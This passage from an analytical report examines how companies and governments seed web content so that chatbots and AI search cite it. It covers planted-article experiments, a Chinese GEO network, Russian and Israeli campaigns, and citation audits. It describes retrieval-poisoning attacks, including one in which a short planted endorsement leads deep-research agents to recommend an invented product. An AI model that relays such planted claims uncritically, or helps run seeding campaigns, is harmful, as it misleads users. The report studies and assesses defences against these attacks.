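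Features that are supposed to attract citations, such as statistics and an early summary, had no detectable effect in the study, which was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds of citation but not a smaller gain. Most controlled tests of rewriting start with a page that the model has already retrieved, so they skip retrieval, the step at which many of the study's pages probably failed.

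### Does existing material protect an answer?

Liu and colleagues compared questions with different amounts of competing material. In April 2026 they wrote 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine publishing platforms that chatbots often cite. The topics were an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed online. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could recognize in an answer. For seven days they asked ten chatbots and AI search services the same questions.

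| Topic | Services that cited a planted article | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers repeating a planted detail, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages exclude services that never cited the planted articles, which overstates the articles' success on the weaker topics. If the experiment's 1,004 answers were split evenly between the topics, planted articles appeared in about 39% of all answers about the concept, 9% about the product and 5% about the opinion.

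The low figure for the opinion fits the contest formula with independent material, in which the same amount of seeding achieves less when more has already been written. But the product was as new to the web as the concept, and it did almost as badly as the opinion. One explanation is that shoppers ask different questions. Liu and colleagues asked what the product was suitable for, how it compared with others and whether to buy it, and pages about real products can help answer all of these. An invented name may therefore do little to protect a seller from competition unless customers use that name in their questions.

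Liu and colleagues tested only one topic of each kind, so the differences could also have other causes, and they don't claim to have isolated one. Invented products can also succeed. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including products, foods and places, chatbots cited a planted post or repeated a detail from one at least once for nine of the topics. The planted posts appeared in 32% of the 2,100 answers, though there were only three posts per topic.

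Existing pages protect an answer less when the question asks for a list, because a manipulator can add an item without discrediting the others. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes an author who spent about $80 on a press release that called their new book on SEO "bestselling". Hundreds of sites carried it, including Yahoo and the Associated Press. When another SEO consultant searched for bestselling SEO books, Google's AI Overview recommended the book and cited the press release.

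Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that placement matters more than volume. They wrote matched pairs of articles about obscure places and put one of each pair on a site that chatbots often cited and the other on a site that chatbots rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first in all five pairs. It took at least 20 posts on a less-cited site to get any result, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got none within a week.

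They also published between one and 20 articles about similar invented topics on Sohu, a Chinese portal. One article brought 24 citations and 20 brought 128, so citations grew roughly in proportion to the number of articles raised to the power 0.56. If the same relationship held between rivals, the exponent r in the Tullock formula would be about 0.56. An actor with four times as many articles as its only rival would then win about 68% of the time, compared with 80% if r were 1. This estimate is rough because they used a different topic for each number of articles and no rival took part.

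### Rivals who hire the same network

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a real GEO operation with many paying clients. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. This led them to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They examined 1,985 of these in detail and found 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Most of these findings are inferred, but a manual check of a sample of the accounts found that about 92% of the method's matches were correct.

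The network mostly promotes ordinary goods such as skincare and liver-support tablets. Its accounts on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, have a median of nine followers, so the articles depend on search engines and chatbots to find them. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of promotional articles from its main Bilibili accounts rose 2.8-fold, largely because more accounts took part. (The true increase may be smaller, since accounts that had disappeared before the study are missing from the earlier figures.)

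In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants the kinds of shopping questions the articles were written to answer. The network's own accounts were the source of 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting copies elsewhere raised the figure to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%, although some of those pages were genuine coverage.

Some of the network's clients seem to compete with each other. In the first set of shopping questions, 53% of answers named at least one client, but only 43% named the client whose articles targeted the question, so at least a tenth of answers named a different client of the same network. A firm that serves several rivals earns money from all of them, whichever one the chatbot names. GEO firms also advertise through the network, and when Tang and colleagues asked which GEO firms were good, 21 of 25 answers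 named one that did.

A second set of questions covered 14 clients with long campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading brand from outside the network in 68%. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five product categories, including exam preparation, but in no more than 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners.

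Clients that had published more articles did not appear more often in the chatbots' answers, and a separate test of 40 clients also gave evidence against a resource advantage. But brands that chatbots ignore could be buying more articles to catch up, which would hide any benefit from volume. Nobody recorded how often the chatbots named these clients before their campaigns began, so the study can't show how much the articles helped or whether campaigns for rival cat foods canceled each other out.

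Chatbots differed in whether they repeated a claim from one bicycle brand's campaign. From June 2024, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming the brand, and many called it the "king" in a supposedly traditional ranking of one king and four queens. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated the ranking in two of three answers, and Gemini also repeated it. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as the king and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion.

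In another case, the chatbots' answers reflected independent facts better. The network had published articles defending a stock-advisory firm that had received a regulatory penalty, but 19 of 25 answers about the firm mentioned the penalty.

### Who gets cited in product comparisons

A seller can influence a chatbot without a hidden network if the chatbot cites the seller's own website. Compare the Cloud's *Competitors are quietly shaping what AI says about your brand* reports figures from Hard Numbers, a marketing consultancy. On questions about British financial technology, 70% of the sources were companies recommending themselves. For firms that store cryptocurrency for clients, 30% of the top 20 sources were comparison pages published by one of the firms being compared. When Hard Numbers asked ChatGPT for reasons not to choose a particular business software provider, competitors' content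 had shaped 70% of the answers.

Hard Numbers audits how brands appear in chatbots, so it benefits if companies worry about this. A citation also doesn't prove that the page changed the answer, and a rival's criticism may be accurate. But the pattern is plausible, because a company's competitors have the strongest reason to write about its faults.

Academic studies support the point that chatbots often rely on pages that interested parties can write. Liu and colleagues examined the ten websites that each of ten services cited most. Ordinary users could publish on six to ten of these sites, depending on the service. Among the pages cited in answers to Tang and colleagues' shopping questions, about half of those with no apparent link to the network were also rankings or buying guides, judging by their titles. Such guides may be honest, but chatbots tend to find them when somebody asks what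 to buy.

Chatbots differ in which websites they cite. Wenxin took 24% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, almost 14 times the share those sites received from the other services. Doubao favored ByteDance's sites to a similar degree. An actor that wants to influence both chatbots may have to publish on different sites for each, which favors actors that can afford wide distribution. According to Wen and colleagues, GEO firms question live chatbots repeatedly to learn which sites each one cites, publish articles there, and use the results to plan the next batch.

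*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), an audit of Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews, concludes that AI search will benefit niche publishers and hurt popular ones. It also warns that optimizing for these systems may be unreliable, because chance has a large effect on which sources appear.

### Google's rule and why it is hard to enforce

In May 2026, after the BBC's test, Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers. Search Engine Land shows that the old definition mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating rankings. The new wording only clarified existing rules. A month earlier, a Google spokesperson had told Phan Nay that the company was already acting against low-quality lists that promoted particular brands.

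Google can demote a spammer's website, as it did with link farms, but spammers may also plant text on other people's sites. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests this problem on agents that run many searches and write a long report with sources. Across 176 questions, between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. The same few pages kept turning up for related questions, so a seller could reach many users by adding a comment to one popular thread.

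The researchers simulated this by altering the search results before the agents received them, without posting anything online. They added about 13 words praising an invented product or service to one result. The altered result reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and the final report named the invented product in 22% to 37%. When the altered result reached the agents, the rate of mentions depended heavily on the topic. Reports mentioned an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of these runs, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%.

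None of the defenses solved the problem. A filter for unnatural writing would have removed the wrong posts, because the planted text was more fluent than what real users wrote. Having a language model check every retrieved page would have added 33% to 61% more model calls. Blocking all user-written sites would stop the attack but also remove honest advice from people who had used the products. Average report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 with this block, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the score doesn't fully capture the value of first-hand experience.

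The simulation included only one attacker and no moderators. On a real forum, a rival could report the planted comment or post its own underneath. After an early version of the work became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks, and they changed how they moderated. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) uses the Cornell Tech work to explain why Google will struggle to enforce its rule at the source.

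Tang and colleagues suggest judging the accounts instead of the text. The network they studied copied titles from one platform to another, often within an hour, and many of its accounts promoted the same obscure client in the same week. Ordinary writers rarely do this. A chatbot could also count a group of copied articles as one source, which would reduce the reward for publishing in bulk. Neither measure would catch a single comment in a Reddit thread.

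### How the Chinese network responded

China's market regulator made AI-generated advertising a priority in January 2026. After the gala, the country's internet regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, and one of its bulletins described malicious GEO as a form of data poisoning.

In Tang and colleagues' data, the number of the network's Bilibili accounts publishing promotional articles each month didn't fall after the gala, but the articles changed. The gala had used ranked lists as its main example, and the share of the network's articles with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. This looks like evasion, but clients may have started to ask for something different.

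The bicycle brand's campaign kept publishing rankings until August. In the first days of September, around the time of the regulator's bulletin, 71 of its 80 new articles were not rankings. Many warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained where the brand really stood.

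## Governments seeding the same chatbots

In December 2020 Facebook removed two networks of fake accounts that had been fighting each other over the Central African Republic. It linked one to people associated with the French military and the other to people associated with the Russian financier Yevgeny Prigozhin. Each network promoted its own country's role in the region and attacked the other's. Operators also befriended the other side's accounts, commented on their posts and accused them of being fake. Facebook said it had never seen two campaigns engage with each other like this. Neither seems to have attracted much of an audience in the country, and only about 5,000 accounts followed the French network's pages.

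Both sides' accusations of fakery were true, but the quarrel ended only when Facebook removed their accounts. Those operators could read each other's posts, but a government that seeds a chatbot can't see which of a rival's pages the model retrieved or what answers other users received. Most of the evidence on such seeding comes from outsiders who ask chatbots a set of questions and count how often one side's material appears in the answers.

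### Four audits of Russian propaganda

The Pravda network, which has published millions of articles, is almost certainly an attempt to shape what certain language models say, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*, the mass publication of propaganda in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it.

Studies disagree about whether the Pravda network's seeding of chatbots works. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, describes a test that other researchers ran a month later. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported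 a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The researchers criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing all of them or its scoring rules, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. But they also used five of NewsGuard's prompts, along with five that closely matched stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked and three about well-known falsehoods.

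| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does, reasoning that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of prompts. That might be true if the network had changed what the models learned in training, but it isn't true of retrieval. Seeding works best where little else has been published, so a successful campaign would show up first on obscure questions. Even when a chatbot cites a Pravda page because of a data void, someone had to publish that page. The study does show that the network had little visible effect on the three well-covered claims.

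It also suggests that false claims often reached the answers by some route other than the Pravda network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30 answers that cited the network, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or associated it with disinformation. The rest presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which might still serve a government that only wants to create doubt.

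*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted a much wider range of sources. The study asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Russian state media, sites tied to Russian intelligence and sites from known covert operations appeared in 18% of the 300 answers. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

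Chatbots cited Russian sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% when the question assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% when the user demanded evidence for one. They also cited Russian sources in answers to nearly a quarter of the questions about Ukraine's military recruitment, and did so least often for questions about refugees. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may explain the difference between topics, but couldn't tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

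Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* describes a July 2026 report by the British think tank Demos. Demos tested five models in three languages on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Prigozhin founded in 2021. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the claim or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. The failure rate is 16.6%, or 47.5% if answers that didn't mention the sanctions count as failures.

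OpenAI objected that it had retired the model Demos tested, and that only developers could use it, through an interface separate from ChatGPT. Mistral, a French developer, said that Demos had tested its raw model rather than its finished product.

| Audit | What it asked about | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
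| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 false claims, mostly obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| The same study | The same claims | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five topics about the war in Ukraine | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one Russian front group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |

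These percentages don't form a trend, because each audit asked different questions and counted something different. Three of the audits started from false claims that Russian sources had already published. Few users ask about those claims, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots handle them than of how often people encounter them.

### What Israel bought

Some of Israel's spending is public because US law requires agents of foreign governments to file their contracts, whereas the Pravda network doesn't publish its budget. In August 2025 Israel's advertising agency hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reported the $6 million contract in September. In it, the firm promised websites that would deliver "GPT framing", meaning they would influence how models such as ChatGPT present a subject.

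By 2026, press reports put the contract at $46.5 million. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each, from April to October. These payments, the first $6 million and a later $9 million add up to the reported total.

Chatbots were only one of the targets. The original contract required at least 80% of the content to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) reports that Israel's campaign also paid for AI-written text messages, advertising in conservative media and outreach to influencers. Some of the texts linked to Parscale's websites, according to The Intercept (2026). The June filing labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising". The share spent on influencing chatbots is unknown and could be small.

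The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* found that Clock Tower X had at least 11 websites by spring 2026. One covers Israeli technology, another publishes fact-checks, and a third publishes arguments that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans. They look independent, but each has a notice that Clock Tower X distributes it on behalf of Israel. Most average a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

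Parscale's team designed the sites by building an imitation AI platform and testing which pages it picked up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organization worked best, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. The team said popular chatbots were using its material, but it declined to provide data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in April 2026, using wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either.

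Drop Site, an investigative news outlet, got a different result in July when it asked Perplexity whether more military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026) reports that Perplexity answered with a single word, "yes", and listed Parscale's site Allyvia as its main source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network.

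The tests used different chatbots and questions and took place months apart, so they don't contradict each other. Perplexity also tends to cite more sources than ChatGPT, which gives a minor site more chances to appear. But none of the published accounts shows whether Perplexity would have answered "yes" without Allyvia.

Drop Site also asked five chatbots about the latest news on another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsor, but Perplexity and Copilot, the two that had cited the network, did not. The overlap could be a coincidence in such a small test, or these two may give less weight to a site's origins.

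Israel also paid for a second operation. The Hanover Institute looks like an American think tank, but an advertising firm called Piro runs it. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes its pace of publication in August 2026. Many of the reports have titles that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" Piro received invoices for $900,000 and $100,000, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, and detection software classified three of the institute's reports as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies.

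The reports don't always support the Israeli government. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* notes that one report describes foreign funding of universities as a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. Occasional concessions like this could make the rest look more credible to models and readers.

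Early tests of Hanover's effect produced conflicting results, even for the same chatbots. Calcalist reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing it in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. Novara Media put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, and none of them used it. Both results could be accurate, because citations change a lot when the same question is repeated.

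### Several states, three conflicts

Most of these tests looked for one government's material at a time, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, looked for material from several at once. For FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), researchers put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025, covering the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan. Each conflict had a neutral set of about 20 questions and one set slanted toward each side. Every prompt ended with an instruction to cite sources.

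Media that FDD considers state-aligned appeared in 57% of responses. The Qatari network Al Jazeera was the third most cited source, after Wikipedia and the US Congress's website. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, appeared in answers to 37% of the questions about Gaza, and China Daily in answers to 20% of those about Taiwan. The Russian outlets Pravda and TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

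The wording of the question hardly affected Al Jazeera's lead. Chatbots cited it for 70% of neutral questions about Gaza and 65% of those slanted toward Israel, such as "How has Hamas disrupted aid deliveries at the Rafah crossing?" But in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, Russian sources appeared more than twice as often when the user demanded pro-Russian evidence. Al Jazeera seems to be a default source on Gaza, while Russian state media seem to depend more on users seeking their view.

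FDD writes that chatbots pointed users to Al Jazeera "52 percent of the time", but it counted only 228 Al Jazeera citations. If all three chatbots answered all 180 questions, they gave about 540 responses, and 52% of those would be about 280. The 52% may instead be the share of questions for which at least one chatbot cited Al Jazeera. If FDD calculated the 57% for state-aligned media in the same way, those media appeared in less than 57% of individual answers.

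FDD's labels are also open to dispute. Its own regional experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. They left out the BBC, which has public funding but editorial freedom, and included Al Jazeera because of its Qatari funding, its ties to the ruling family and Qatar's lack of press freedom. Someone who gave more weight to Al Jazeera's reporting and less to its ownership might classify it differently, which would sharply lower the main result. The list also includes Singapore's Channel News Asia and the websites of Chinese embassies.

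A state source can be the right one to cite. One neutral question was about Russia's stated justifications for the invasion, and another was about China's position on the war. Answering these without any Russian or Chinese source would arguably be worse.

A citation does not show that the answer adopted the source's view. FDD found that answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to. In its main example, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza while citing articles that gave figures of 70% and 81%. FDD calls this a serious factual divergence, but the articles measured something different, since the 70% covered no-go zones and the 81% included areas under displacement orders.

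FDD wants AI companies to build their own lists of state-aligned outlets and demote them. Such a list would itself affect the contest. If it included Al Jazeera but missed Clock Tower X's websites, which look like independent projects, it would help Israel against Qatar. Automated labels might not be much fairer. When FDD asked Claude to identify the state-aligned outlets among its sources, Claude missed Iran's Press TV and the Palestinian Authority's news agency.

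### Open archives and blocked crawlers

FDD argues that state media do well mainly because they are free and widely distributed and publish a lot. Al Jazeera has more than a million freely accessible articles and doesn't block the main search crawlers. Many Western newspapers have paywalls or refuse AI crawlers because AI companies don't pay them. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles to answer questions, which goes further than blocking them from training on the articles.

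Blocking makes sense for a newspaper that wants to be paid, but it also removes independent material from the pool. Suppose a question has 100 units of independent material and two opposed campaigns of 10 units each. The independent share is 83%. If 71 of the 100 units disappear behind blocks, it falls to 59%, although neither campaign has published anything new. (The 71% figure counts sites rather than articles, so the real loss for any given question could be much larger or smaller.)

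The explanation is plausible, and the two sources that chatbots cited more than Al Jazeera are also free to read. But FDD didn't compare independent outlets that allow crawlers with similar ones that block them, so it can't separate the effect of access from the effects of Al Jazeera's size, reputation or focus on the Middle East. A newspaper's reporting can also reach an answer even if the newspaper blocks crawlers, though the newspaper may get no credit. When the Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools, several seemed to bypass publishers' instructions to crawlers, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of articles.

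In a follow-up test, FDD asked its questions through the developer interface instead of the ordinary chat window. The share of Gaza questions that brought up Al Jazeera fell from 70% to 45%, citations of Anadolu on the neutral Gaza questions fell from 14 to 2, and Pravda appeared at about a fifth of its previous rate. The outlets' archives were just as open in both tests, so something in the chatbots' set-up, perhaps the search tool or the model version, must also affect which states get cited. The choice of search engine may matter too. Claude cited Pravda for casualty figures in Ukraine, but FDD found no Pravda page in the first 100 Google results for the same question.

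The audits are harder to compare because they did not all use the same interface. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and FDD's main test both used ordinary chat windows, while Demos tested at least one model available only to developers. A difference between their results could come from the interface rather than from any change in Russian propaganda.

### What money and volume can't buy

A large archive is also useless if crawlers can't read it. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, for material from several state-linked operations. It found 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers find its pages by publishing a directory of them.

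Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media content, had less success. Many of its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive holds those pages without their text. Its operators could presumably fix this easily if they noticed. Some of the network's press releases are on pages that don't need a script, and the archive holds their full text.

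Being in the Common Crawl archive doesn't guarantee that a page will be used to train a model either, because developers filter what they collect. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It couldn't reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

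The RT result shows that the article was in the training data, but not that a finished chatbot would endorse its claims. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its millions of articles, so the test couldn't show whether those articles have affected training.

The same caution applies to Israel. Common Crawl began archiving Clock Tower X's sites in early 2026. According to Responsible Statecraft, Drop Site's investigation found that several chatbots had been trained on data from those sites. Their presence in Common Crawl makes that possible but, as Reliable Russian News shows, doesn't prove it.

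A large budget doesn't solve these problems by itself. Commercial sellers offer similar services for a tiny fraction of what Israel pays, so money probably isn't what limits a government's output of pages. Hanover produced about 14 reports a day on roughly $1 million. Money is more useful for translations, original reporting and a large archive, which are slow to build. Al Jazeera built its archive over two decades, largely with Qatari money, so its position also reflects a government's resources. Israel couldn't match it in a year by hiring a contractor.

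Credibility is harder to acquire, so several of these operations imitate it. Hanover presents itself as a think tank, and the Foundation to Battle Injustice as a human rights group. This might help with a model that gives more weight to institutions than to individuals, as the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments did. But a false identity can suddenly stop working if a platform learns who is behind it. Chatbots cite Al Jazeera, by contrast, even though its ownership is public.

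The Pravda network is the best evidence that volume alone achieves little. The network has published millions of articles, but Maristany de las Casas found only two links to it in 300 chatbot answers, far fewer than to other Russian sources. Volume may still matter on topics that nobody else has written about. The network's pages appeared in 11% of answers to the ten narrow prompts in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

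### Looking for campaigns that cancel out

None of these cases shows two governments' campaigns canceling each other out. The audits of Russian propaganda counted only Russian material, so the published percentages would be the same even if Ukrainian government pages had neutralized it in half of the answers. Reporters who looked for Israel's websites in chatbots' answers likewise didn't count Qatari or Turkish sources in those answers.

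Gaza is the most promising topic to study, because several governments' material already competes there. FDD finished collecting its answers on 12 November 2025, only weeks after Parscale's operation began publishing. FDD has released its questions and data, so researchers could repeat the audit and count Israeli-funded sites alongside Al Jazeera and Anadolu. They would also need to ask each question with one side's pages removed, then the other's, then both. If Allyvia replaced an Al Jazeera link but the answer stayed the same, the two sites would have competed for a citation without affecting what the user learned.

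Opposing sides probably meet most directly on Wikipedia, which chatbots cited for 80% of FDD's questions. Rival websites can both stay online, but a Wikipedia article has only one current version, so one editor's change can erase another's. FDD cites an investigation by the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organization, that identified at least 30 editors who worked together to change coverage of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Editors have also fought over the articles on hummus and falafel. Rival edits could cancel out before a chatbot retrieves the page, and an audit of chatbots' answers would miss the contest.

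The evidence for escalation covers only Israel, whose payments to Clock Tower X grew from $1.5 million a month under the first contract to $4.5 million a month in 2026. Axios reports that Parscale started the project because he thought AI platforms were drawing mainly on anti-Israel information. But much of the new money went to advertising aimed at people, and no public record shows Qatar, Turkey or anyone else spending more in response. They may have had no reason to, if chatbots were already citing Al Jazeera for most questions about Gaza.
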